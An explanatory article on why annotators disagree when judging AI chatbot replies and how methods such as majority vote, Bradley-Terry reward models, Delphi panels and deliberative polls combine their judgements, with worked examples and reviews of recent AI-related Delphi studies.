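# Delphi panels and deliberative polls for combining conflicting human feedback on AI behaviour

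## Why do people who judge AI behaviour disagree, and how are their judgements usually combined?

Companies that build AI chatbots rely on people to tell them how a chatbot should behave. Usually, a person reads two possible replies to the same request and says which is better. Developers call these people annotators and their judgements preference data, which they use both to train a system and to test it. Annotators often disagree, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule, which turns many people's judgements into one result. The usual rules count or average people's first answers. An older idea, from forecasting and democratic theory, is to show people each other's answers and reasons, ask them again, and combine only the later answers. Researchers have begun to try this on questions about AI. Whether the later answers are better depends largely on why people disagreed in the first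 place.

### How comparisons train a model

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect comparisons of replies from annotators and use them to train a reward model, which takes a request and a reply and returns a single number, higher for replies that people would probably prefer. In the last step, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The annotators' judgements affect this step only through the scores. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but they need the same preference data.

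Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of a comparison made by an AI model at less than a cent. Developers now get much of their preference data from AI models, some of which apply a list of written principles. People can still disagree about those principles, and as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, someone must decide who gets a say in them.

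Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagree. They obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of replies and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. After setting aside pairs where every annotator saw a tie or had only a slight preference, they found that annotators preferred different replies in 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

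### Four sources of disagreement

Four sources of disagreement matter when people judge AI behaviour: mistakes, unclear instructions, missing knowledge and different values. This list is slightly adapted from Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026). Their paper, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draws on a review of 132 publications on annotation quality and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), Sandri and colleagues reached nearly the same list in 2023 from work on offensive language.

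Some disagreements come from **mistakes**, which are judgements the annotator would withdraw on a second look. The people Harvey and colleagues interviewed blamed tiredness and shortcuts, such as judging the sentiment of a text by its keywords. An annotator who does this will label "hardly what I'd call wonderful service" as positive. Discussion can remove this kind of disagreement, since a colleague only has to point out the misread sentence. Asking the same annotator again a week later may also remove it, without any social pressure. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which only 56 reported such a check.

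**Unclear instructions.** In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had annotators rank replies to requests about self-harm, and some favoured replies that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. Discussion among annotators would quickly reveal a gap like this in the instructions, but only the people who wrote them can say what they want. Annotators who resolve it themselves may agree on a reading that nobody at the company intended, which would raise the agreement figures without correcting the data. Harvey and colleagues make this point in a broader criticism of treating agreement as a measure of quality.

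Annotators may **lack knowledge** that a judgement requires. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), lay participants rated medical answers written by doctors or by a language model. They rated the model's answers that four physicians had marked as low in accuracy about as highly as the doctors' own. The model was an early one, but the finding concerns the readers. If one of ten such annotators were a physician, discussion might correct the others, provided they recognised the physician's expertise. Ten laypeople would lack the knowledge to correct each other, and they might well agree from the start. Sometimes nobody can supply the missing fact. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a reclaimed slur. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it, and annotators who see only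 the text cannot find that out by talking.

**Different values.** Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented mental-health messages on eight scales from 1 to 5. Reliability was poor on every scale. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the scores varied only because the replies did, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists differed most on whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. Psychiatrist A gave 170 replies a 4 on this scale, and psychiatrist C gave 163 of them a 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion. C explained in an interview that a reply earned a high score only if it expressly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional.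 A was satisfied if the reply did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

These psychiatrists had attended a 90-minute calibration session beforehand, where they rated practice examples and discussed their discrepancies as a group. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement was a conflict of values that better measurement cannot resolve. I would not draw so strong a conclusion from three raters, especially since they discussed only the practice examples and not the 360 replies themselves.

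The disagreement over reminders also comes partly from the instructions. Harvey and colleagues list clearer instructions as a remedy for value-laden disagreement, and a rubric that reserved the top marks for replies in which the chatbot says it is an AI would have brought the scores together at once. But A and C would have disagreed just as much about how a chatbot ought to treat a patient. Discussion may change people's values when they hear a consideration that is new to them, but their scores can also converge while they continue to disagree.

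Zhang and colleagues sorted small samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by hand to find their causes. Errors in the replies played a part in 14 per cent of the MultiPref disagreements and 24 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Differences over length were more common, at 38 and 44 per cent, and in about a fifth of cases the request itself could be read in two ways. Whether to comply or refuse accounted for only 5 and 4 per cent. These shares are approximate, partly because the three authors who sorted the same examples agreed only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Discussion has little to correct when people disagree about length, because preferring short answers is not an error.

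### Six votes to four

One disputed request in the MultiPref data was for concepts to put in a video game whose aim is to overthrow the US government. One reply refused, and the other took up the idea enthusiastically. Suppose ten annotators compare the two and six prefer the refusal.

Majority vote, which Zhang and colleagues describe as standard practice, records only that the refusal is better. It discards the four dissenting votes, the margin and everyone's reasons, so a vote of ten to nothing would leave the same record. Annotators often also report how strongly they prefer one response, on scales with as many as eight steps, but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the scale to better or worse before training the reward model.

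The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 on which most reward models rest, can keep the margin. Let *r* be the reward for the refusal and *c* the reward for the compliant reply. The probability *P* that a person prefers the refusal is then

P = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − c)))

Only the gap *r* − *c* matters; adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded judgements most probable. With all ten judgements in the data, that means maximising 6 ln P + 4 ln(1 − P), and the maximum lies at P = 0.6, the share of annotators who chose the refusal. The same holds generally, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains: fitting moves the predicted win rates towards the observed ones. Setting P to 0.6 gives exp(r − c) = 0.6 / 0.4, and so

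r − c = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

An even split would give a gap of 0, and a nine-to-one split would give a gap of ln 9, about 2.2. If developers train only on the majority label, this pair has no best gap, because the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. Only the rest of the data and stopping training early limit the gap.

Bradley-Terry also loses information, but the loss is harder to see. It gives the same gap, ln 1.5, whether ten people are each nearly indifferent and would choose the refusal six times in ten, or six would always choose it and four never would. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, traces the problem to the method's assumption that everyone shares one hidden standard and reports it with random noise. That assumption describes mistakes fairly well but is false for psychiatrists A and C.

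The last stage of training can then turn a narrow margin into a near-certain behaviour. Developers usually maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original odds between two replies by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. If six in ten annotators preferred the refusal, the gap is ln 1.5. With β at 0.1 and an original model equally likely to give either reply, the odds of refusal become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the trained model refuses about 98% of the time.

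Even the 60 per cent is an ideal that real reward models don't match, because they mostly score replies that no annotator has seen. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on every individual judgement and found that the models favoured one reply about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The models were slightly worse than chance at detecting which pairs were contested.

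### What agreement would mean

Whether the four dissenters are a problem depends on the role annotators are meant to play. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Developers rarely state which one they intend, and they often mix them.

Annotators may serve as an extension of the designers, applying the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. On this view, the vote on the video game is only a forecast of what the designers would say. If the designers would have complied, the six are wrong, and would be even if there were ten of them. Agreement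 among annotators is valuable when it matches the designers' view, which the designers can check by labelling a sample themselves.

Annotators may instead supply evidence, and Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks. On a factual matter, such as whether a medication dose is correct, agreement suggests the answer is right as long as people reached it independently. Eleven independent annotators who are each right 60 per cent of the time will produce a correct majority about 75 per cent of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the vote is unanimous but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Discussion can make each person more accurate but also less independent. If the question is what a community finds offensive, a six-to-four split among ten annotators shows roughly how the community is divided. A panel that discusses the question until everyone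 agrees represents the community less well, because the community has not had that discussion.

Annotators may instead hold authority. Coyne compares a representative group of them to a small legislature, whose decisions give the developer reason to act because of who the members are. This role suits politically controversial requests, where reasonable people go on disagreeing and no independent standard settles the question. If the group splits six to four, the majority decides, but the minority hasn't made an error. The annotators don't need to converge, and agreement wouldn't be a sign that they were right. It might make the decision more accepted, if those who gave way did so freely. A unanimous vote reached because nobody wanted to be the last holdout would have less authority than a six-to-four vote in which everyone voted honestly.

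The roles conflict in practice. A company that drops annotators for disagreeing with its staff cannot credibly present the results as the public's judgement. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that they could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Some of the disagreement in preference data may come from that confusion alone.

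Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and their paper doesn't cover how they would do so. Delphi panels and deliberative polls are two procedures for this kind of deliberation. In the Delphi method, panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers and answer again. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample takes the same survey before and after briefing and discussion. Annotators can also look at one another's labels and reconsider their own. All three methods let people revise their answers before anyone combines them, so a six-to-four split may change before the answers are counted.

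## How does a Delphi panel work, round by round?

The Delphi method began as a way to get a usable estimate from experts when nobody had the data to calculate one. According to Daye (2018), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, developed the ideas behind it from 1948.

Their first experiment was about nuclear war. Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, explain that the experts had to think like a Soviet planner, choose industrial targets in the United States, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The alternative was a computer model that was almost too large for the machines of the time and would still have relied on guesses about Soviet policy. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and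 an electronics engineer. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that their first anonymous estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a hundredfold difference. After several more questionnaires, the estimates ranged from 167 to 360, about a twofold difference, though nobody has been able to check whether they were right.

RAND finished its report in 1951 and kept it secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer then described the experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), which Khodyakov (2023) calls the first journal article on the method. They wrote that the method's purpose was to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. A 1964 RAND forecast on topics including automation, space travel and population control made the method known outside the defence world. By 1974, Linstone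 and Turoff thought there might have been a thousand or more Delphi studies. Users have disagreed since then about whether consensus should be the purpose.

### What the four features are meant to prevent

In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) define a Delphi by four features: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a group answer calculated statistically. Each feature addresses a problem that arises in committees.

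Anonymity protects the panel from dominant members. Panellists fill in a questionnaire alone, and none of them learns who gave which answer. Dalkey (1969) observed in *The Delphi Method*, an account of later RAND experiments, that the person who talks most in a meeting strongly influences the group's opinion, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Rank has a similar effect, but a junior doctor who would not contradict a professor in person can do so anonymously.

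People who have defended a position aloud lose face if they drop it. Repeated rounds let panellists change their answers in private. Someone who changes a rating from 3 to 6 on the second questionnaire doesn't have to explain the change, because the other panellists never knew about the 3.

Controlled feedback is the summary that organisers send out between rounds. Dalkey saw it as a way to reduce noise, meaning talk that serves the interests of the speakers or the group rather than helping to solve the problem. A summary also covers the views of quiet panellists as fully as those of talkative ones. But it gives the organisers a lot of power, since they decide what everyone reads. Common reasons for a Delphi to fail, according to Linstone and Turoff, include poor summaries and organisers who impose their own view of the problem.

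The group's answer is usually the median of the final round. Every member counts towards this result, even if opinions remain widely spread. Dalkey considered the statistical answer a protection against pressure to conform, because nobody has to give way for the panel to have an answer. The protection is incomplete, because a panellist who sees the median knows exactly how far their answer is from it. Rowe and Wright accept that feedback of bare averages may encourage the pressure that Delphi was supposed to remove.

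Researchers have mostly tested the method on questions with known answers. Dalkey's team asked students things like how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one comparison over 20 questions, the anonymous group's median was closer to the truth on 13 and the face-to-face group's consensus on 7, a difference small enough to be chance. Rowe and Wright later counted the published comparisons and found that Delphi beat ordinary discussion groups by five studies to one, with one tie. It also beat the plain average of people who never interacted, by twelve studies to two, with two ties. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND itself, argued against using Delphi at all until experiments had put its principles on a scientific footing.

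Those scores are of limited help to a developer deciding what a chatbot should do. No reference work contains the answer, so nobody can grade the panel for accuracy. Organisers instead check whether the panellists agree and whether they have stopped changing their answers.

### Nine panellists and one question

Suppose a user has taken an antidepressant for a year and asks a chatbot how to come off it. The chatbot replies with a week-by-week schedule for lowering the dose and advises the user to check it with a doctor or pharmacist. A developer asks nine people to rate this reply from 1 (never acceptable) to 9 (entirely acceptable). The panel and the names below are fictional. Real panellists would not see the names.

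Nine panellists is a reasonable number, since Rowe and Wright recommend between five and 20. They also recommend choosing people who know about different parts of the problem, so this panel includes doctors, a pharmacist, patients and a lawyer. Knowledge of the subject matters more than size. In a 1971 study that Rowe and Wright cite, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions.

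The classical procedure starts with an open round, in which panellists write down the issues they think matter and the organisers turn these into a questionnaire. Most organisers now skip this step and write the questions themselves, as the developer has done here.

In round one, each panellist gives a rating and a short reason. From lowest to highest, the ratings are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 8. The median, or middle rating, is 5. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the ratings. With nine ratings, the ends of that half (the quartiles) are the third and seventh ratings, 3 and 7, so the width is 4.

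The organisers then send everyone the same summary, which gives the median, the quartiles, the number of people who chose each rating, and the reasons without names. Panellists also get a reminder of their own rating. Ada, who gave a 2, has written that stopping a psychiatric drug is a medical decision and an unlicensed company should have no part in it. Ben also gave a 2, but his reason is that schedules differ between drugs and a chatbot won't notice if the patient relapses. Ines, the pharmacist, gave an 8. In her experience, people who ask this question have already decided to stop, and without a schedule some will stop overnight, which makes withdrawal symptoms more likely. Hugo, who also gave an 8, adds that health services already publish schedules of this kind.

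RAND's early panels collected fewer reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a procedure in which only panellists whose answers fell outside the interquartile range had to defend or reconsider them. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone to explain their answers, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Ada and Ben did this, and a chatbot that checked on the patient every week might satisfy Ben but would make matters worse for Ada.

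In round two, four people change their ratings. Cleo had assumed that a refusal would send users to their doctor, but she is less sure after reading the pharmacist's comment and goes from 3 to 5. Dev goes from 4 to 6 and Eve from 5 to 6. Hugo goes from 8 to 7 because he hadn't considered relapse. The median rises to 6 and the quartiles are now 5 and 7. Ada stays at 2 and writes a reply for the next summary, arguing that the danger of stopping overnight is a reason to warn people against it, which the chatbot can do without giving them a schedule.

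In round three, Cleo moves up to 6 and Finn moves from 6 to 7, but neither explains why. Everyone else repeats their previous rating, and the organisers stop.

| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eve | Finn | Gita | Hugo | Ines | Median | Quartiles | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 3 and 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 and 7 | 2 |
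| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 and 7 | 1 |

The table cannot show why anyone changed their rating. Dev may have changed his because he found the pharmacist's argument convincing, or because he noticed that his 4 was below the median.

### Has the panel agreed?

Whether the panel has agreed depends on the consensus threshold. If the organisers decided beforehand that an interquartile range of 1 or less would count as agreement, it has. Another common threshold is a percentage of ratings within a band. If the organisers required 75 per cent of ratings to be between 7 and 9, the panel has not agreed, because only four of the nine ratings (44 per cent) are that high. Most of the ratings are close together, but they fall on either side of the band's lower edge. A band of 6–8 would include seven of the nine ratings (78 per cent), and the panel would pass. Organisers who chose the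 band after seeing the ratings could therefore choose which result to report.

The interquartile range also leaves out the two people at each end of a panel this size. Ada and Ben could both drop to 1 in protest without changing the median or the quartiles.

An even more awkward problem with small panels is that statisticians calculate quartiles in more than one way. The quartiles in the table were calculated by counting the median in both the lower and upper halves of the ratings. Another convention leaves it out of both, and Excel has a function for each. Leaving it out makes the lower half in round three 2, 2, 6 and 6, so the lower quartile is 4, midway between 2 and 6. The upper quartile is still 7, so the interquartile range is 3 and the panel no longer counts as having reached consensus.

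Kendall's W measures whether panellists put several items in the same order, so it needs more than one question. Each panellist ranks the items, and the organisers add up the ranks that each item received. For *m* panellists and *k* items with no tied ranks,

W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between the items' rank totals and the average total. W is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if the totals are all equal.

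Suppose the nine panellists also rank two other replies, one explaining a blood-test result and one recommending an over-the-counter painkiller. All nine rank the blood-test reply as the most acceptable. Six put the painkiller second and the antidepressant schedule third, and three reverse those two. The rank totals are 9, 21 and 24, with an average of 18. S is therefore 81 + 9 + 36 = 126, and W is 1,512 / 1,944, or 0.78.

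That looks like strong agreement, but only about the order. If Ada rated the three replies 4, 3 and 2 and Gita rated them 9, 8 and 7, their rankings would be identical, even though Gita would let the chatbot send all three and Ada would be unhappy with every one. W is useful when a developer has to decide which of many problems to work on first, but it is a poor guide to whether people would permit something.

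### When to stop

Organisers usually stop when answers are stable, meaning that they barely change between rounds. They can measure this by counting the people who changed their rating. Four of the nine panellists (44 per cent) did so between rounds one and two, and two (22 per cent) between rounds two and three. Organisers can also compare the tallies of how many people chose each rating. Round two had one 5, three 6s and two 7s, while round three had no 5, three 6s and three 7s. The tally looks as if one person had moved from 5 to 7, a change of 11 per cent. With a limit of 15 per cent, the panel is stable by the tally but not by the head count. Counting people is safer, since two panellists who swapped ratings would leave the tally unchanged.

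The number of rounds varies. Rowe and Wright suggest that three structured rounds are generally enough, but the evidence is thin. One study found that estimates improved until the fourth round, and another found that accuracy peaked in the third and then fell. Each extra round also shrinks the panel, because some panellists drop out.

Answers can be stable without any agreement. If five panellists give a 2 and four give an 8 in every round, the interquartile range stays at 6. The median is 2, but it would jump to 8 if one of the five changed to an 8, so reporting the median alone would be about as uninformative as averaging the two psychiatrists' scores in the earlier example. RAND's forecasters occasionally saw opinion gather around two separate values like this. Rowe and Wright say it would be a mistake to add rounds to try to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental grounds for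 their different answers. The developer would learn more from a description of the two camps and their reasons.

### Real-time, wideband and policy Delphi

Each of the main variants changes one part of this procedure.

Real-time Delphi has no fixed rounds. Linstone and Turoff described an early form in which a computer did most of the work of compiling answers, so nobody had to wait for the next questionnaire. In current web versions, panellists answer a question, immediately see the median, quartiles and reasons so far, and can change their answer as often as they like until the organisers close the site. This is quicker, but the organisers have to settle the format beforehand. With paper rounds, they could have taken up Ada's suggestion after round two and added a question about a warning without a schedule. Without rounds, people also revise with unequal information, because the first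 person to answer sees an almost empty summary and the last sees nearly everyone's views. Organisers need to save the answer each person gave before seeing the summary, so they have an independent starting point for comparison.

Wideband Delphi, which the software engineer Barry Boehm popularised around 1980 for estimating software project costs, brings back open discussion. The panel meets to discuss the task, then members write down their estimates privately. They see an anonymous summary, meet again to discuss where their estimates differ most, and make new estimates privately. In these meetings, Eve could ask Ada whether she would object to a schedule copied word for word from a health service's website, and get an answer in seconds. But Ada would have to defend her position in front of eight people, most of whom disagree with her.

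It is doubtful whether discussion improves accuracy. Dalkey had 23 people answer 20 questions, then answer again after seeing the group's median and quartiles, and a third time after discussion in groups of two or three. The feedback made the overall median more accurate on eight questions and less accurate on four. The discussion then made it more accurate on nine and less accurate on eight. Rowe and Wright reviewed studies of the nominal group technique, a close relative of wideband Delphi that also puts discussion between private estimates. Two studies found the technique more accurate than Delphi, three found no notable difference, and one found Delphi more accurate. For a question about acceptable behaviour, the better reason for discussion is that people can find out what the others mean.

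A policy Delphi has a different purpose, which is to bring out the strongest opposing positions, so organisers may pick panellists who are unlikely ever to agree. Murray Turoff, who introduced the method in 1969 and explains it in a chapter of his book with Linstone, held that a policy question has "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". The panel first defines the issue, lists the options, and takes initial positions. Panellists then give the reasons for their disagreements, judge one another's reasons, and reconsider the options. They typically rate the options for desirability and feasibility, and the supporting arguments for importance and validity. This would take about five rounds, but organisers often fit it into three by drafting the obvious options themselves and asking for positions and assumptions at the start.

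In a 1970 exercise on US civil defence, panellists marked whether the government should do certain things and wrote the best arguments they could for the various sides. They began with about seventy items and produced roughly eight times as much material as they received. Turoff noticed that some participants in such exercises start out believing that their opponents simply don't understand the problem. They discover only in the third round, to their shock, that the other side thinks it has a case too.

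A policy Delphi on the antidepressant question would set out three options early on: the schedule, Ada's warning without a schedule, and a refusal. It would also separate her objection to companies practising medicine from Ben's worry about relapse, a distinction that is lost in the median of 6. This approach suits disputes over values better than a search for consensus does. Its drawback is that a developer who commissions one still has to choose what the chatbot will say, because Turoff intended the method to leave the decision to someone else.

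### What organisers have to report

Organisers have so many choices that the statement "the panel reached consensus" means very little on its own. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) lists 35 items that researchers should report when they use Delphi or another consensus method. These include how they chose the panellists, what they counted as consensus and why, what feedback panellists received, whether answers were anonymous, and how many people took part in each round. The checklist covers only disclosure and doesn't set a consensus threshold or a number of rounds, so a badly designed panel could comply with it in full. It is also a guideline for biomedical research, so a company that convenes a panel on its chatbot's behaviour has no obligation to follow it.

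Gattrell and colleagues used a Delphi panel themselves to shorten the checklist from 56 items. They recruited 72 people, of whom 58 completed the first round, 54 the second and 51 the third. That retention is respectable for a Delphi, but three in ten recruits did not complete the third round.

Such losses can change a result when the people who leave are the ones who disagree. Turoff warned that dissenters often drop out if organisers don't explore their views, which produces an artificial consensus. If Ada and Ben had left after round two and the other seven had given the same ratings in round three, those ratings would have been 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The median would have been 7 instead of 6, which would have put the schedule in the acceptable band.

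## How have Delphi panels been applied to AI?

In most Delphi studies on AI, experts have assessed its risks rather than how a chatbot should behave. In a large recent example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of harm, from discrimination to cyberattacks. Panels on what a chatbot should say are rarer and smaller. Some researchers have also used AI models as panellists, either alongside people or in place of them.

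### 272 experts and 24 risks

Experts needed two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. They answered online from September to November 2025. Each rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

The panellists judged the severity of each risk by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion within five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. On scales from 1 to 5, they also rated how vulnerable seven groups (such as AI users and AI developers) and 14 industries were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for dealing with it.

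Before the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of the panel's ratings, other people's comments without names, and an AI-written summary of those comments. For example, the model condensed 12 comments on the risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals into a paragraph, and experts could open the full list underneath. This gave the model some influence over the feedback, although the organisers checked its summaries.

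Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual. With precautions, the average stayed above 10 per cent for five risks. Saeri and colleagues set no consensus threshold for severity, and they report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was.

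The researchers set a consensus threshold for ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The panel rated AI users and the affected public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies as the most responsible. The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. When the median rating for a group facing a particular risk was 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), the panel reached consensus 81 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent when the median was 3 ("moderately vulnerable").

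### How the scale affects the consensus rule

The consensus rule probably accounts for part of the gap between 81 and 14 per cent. It required at least 90 per cent of ratings to be within one point of the median. The methods section adds that more than 60 per cent must be exactly on the median, but the supplement puts that threshold at 50 per cent and the figure captions omit the condition.

The 90 per cent rule may be no stricter for a median of 5 than for a median of 3, even though only two ratings (4 and 5) are within a point of 5, while three (2, 3 and 4) are within a point of 3. People can rate too far above or below a median of 3, but only too far below a median of 5, and ratings that miss in either direction count towards the permitted 10 per cent.

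Suppose experts' opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Each expert gives the nearest available rating, so anyone whose opinion is off the top of the scale gives a 5. If the curve is centred on 5, about 93 per cent of ratings are 4 or 5 and the panel has reached consensus. If it is centred on 3, about 87 per cent are 2, 3 or 4 and the panel has not reached consensus, even though opinions are equally spread out in both cases.

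The extra condition makes the difference larger. A median of 5 means that more than half the ratings are 5s, which always satisfies the 50 per cent version, but a median of 3 does not require half the ratings to be 3s. In the example, 69 per cent of ratings are on the median when the median is at the end of the scale, and only 38 per cent when it is in the middle. The condition is useful because without it a panel split evenly between 2, 3 and 4 would count as agreeing completely.

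The experts may still have agreed more about the most exposed groups, since the gap is large and the bell curve is only an illustration. But the two percentages alone aren't enough to establish that they did.

### Did the experts learn from each other?

Saeri and colleagues say that Delphi lets experts learn from each other's reasoning while reducing conformity. They add that people can correct misunderstandings over the rounds, which distinguishes stable consensus from premature convergence. Testing either claim requires knowing how many experts changed their ratings, whether they moved towards the median, and what reasons they gave, which the paper doesn't report. In the supplement, they say they considered defining consensus by stability but thought readers would find it harder to interpret. They have published their data, so other researchers may be able to check some of this.

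The design of the questionnaire will complicate any such check. In later rounds, the survey filled in each expert's previous answers. This saved work for experts with many ratings to give, but it also let them keep an answer without any effort. An unchanged rating may therefore reflect a firm opinion or just a wish to finish.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) describes a smaller exercise in which experts rated 48 statements about education. Between the second and third rounds, 87.8 per cent of individual ratings stayed the same. By round two, the panel had agreed on 29 statements, but on none of the four about emotions. The organisers then added concrete examples, and two more statements reached consensus. The interquartile range for one of these, on diversity as a resource, fell from 1.5 to 0. The examples may have made the statement clearer, or the experts who had disagreed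 may have followed the group.

Comments from the 272-expert panel show that at least some experts read what others had written and disagreed with it. One was surprised that so few colleagues considered the arts and recreation sector highly exposed to toxic content. Another dismissed a common argument about biased training data as "hand-waving". The authors published only three to five excerpts per risk, so readers can't tell how often experts changed their views to match the group's.

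At least one misunderstanding remained after all three rounds. When experts rated responsibility for "AI welfare and rights", some were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans. The authors left the item out of their main figures. As with the suicide hotline in OpenAI's instructions, the people who wrote the question had to fix the problem.

The authors regard the remaining disputes about vulnerability as largely factual, so better evidence could settle them, but they see disputes about responsibility as largely about values. For example, experts disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power should be responsible for harm caused by interactions between AI systems, a question that more data would not settle.

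### Panels on what a chatbot should say

The study closest to the antidepressant example is *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions* (Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted a list of warning signs that a chatbot should watch for and a minimum response to each. They invited 336 experts in October 2024, of whom 52 took part and 39 finished both rounds. About 94 per cent worked in Italy, nearly nine in ten were clinical psychologists, and most had no more than five years' experience.

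In round one, the experts rated 14 problem areas for relevance from 1 to 5 and suggested changes. They replaced diagnoses with symptoms, on the grounds that a chatbot should not diagnose anyone, and separated suicidal thoughts from suicidal intent. In round two, they saw the group's scores and comments and rated a revised list. An area stayed on the list if at least 70 per cent of the panel gave it a 4 or 5 and the interquartile range of its scores was below 2. Fourteen areas passed and seven failed.

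Two of the seven were psychotic symptoms and manic symptoms. The experts knew that these were serious, but argued that a chatbot could not reliably detect them from text. That is a claim about technology, and only two of the 39 experts specialised in how people interact with computers. They also made it before April 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. A developer who treated the 14 areas as a complete checklist would have no rule for a user who believed that the television was sending them orders. An item can fail a consensus threshold for reasons unrelated to its importance, so the reasons have to be kept with the result.

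The study set no consensus threshold for the chatbot's behaviour. For each area, the experts chose the least that the chatbot should do from six options, ranging from sympathetic listening to giving emergency contact details, and the researchers adopted the most popular option. With 39 voters and six options, eight votes could be enough to win. Unsurprisingly, the chosen options have the chatbot direct people to human services for suicidal intent or abuse, and let it handle mild anxiety itself. The experts also ranked the 14 areas by priority, with a Kendall's W of 0.78, but that figure measures agreement only on the ranking, not on how the chatbot should respond.

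Bolpagni and colleagues did not put the list into a working chatbot, leaving that to future research. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (2026) describes a panel that chose 25 test questions and agreed on criteria for useful and safe answers. In its second round, the panel reviewed the mistakes in models' answers and wrote instructions to prevent them, which the researchers, rather than a developer, then tried on one model. The researchers call this a modified Delphi. Panellists scored material independently but then met to settle the questions, so they gave up at least some of their anonymity.

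Delphi panels can also produce the standards used to evaluate a model. *Development of a Comprehensive Evaluation Scale for LLM-Powered Counseling Chatbots* used a two-round panel to produce a rating scale for counselling chatbots. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* uses an existing Delphi as an answer key. Of the 77 surgeons who began that Delphi, 58 completed three rounds. Propositions with at least 75 per cent support counted as strong agreement. Those with 50 to 75 per cent went back to the panel and then needed only 66 per cent to count as moderate agreement, so a proposition at 70 per cent could pass without anyone changing their mind. The paper warns that the key records expert opinion, not clinical truth. An answer that differs from the key may be wrong, or may reflect the practice of surgeons who weren't on the panel.

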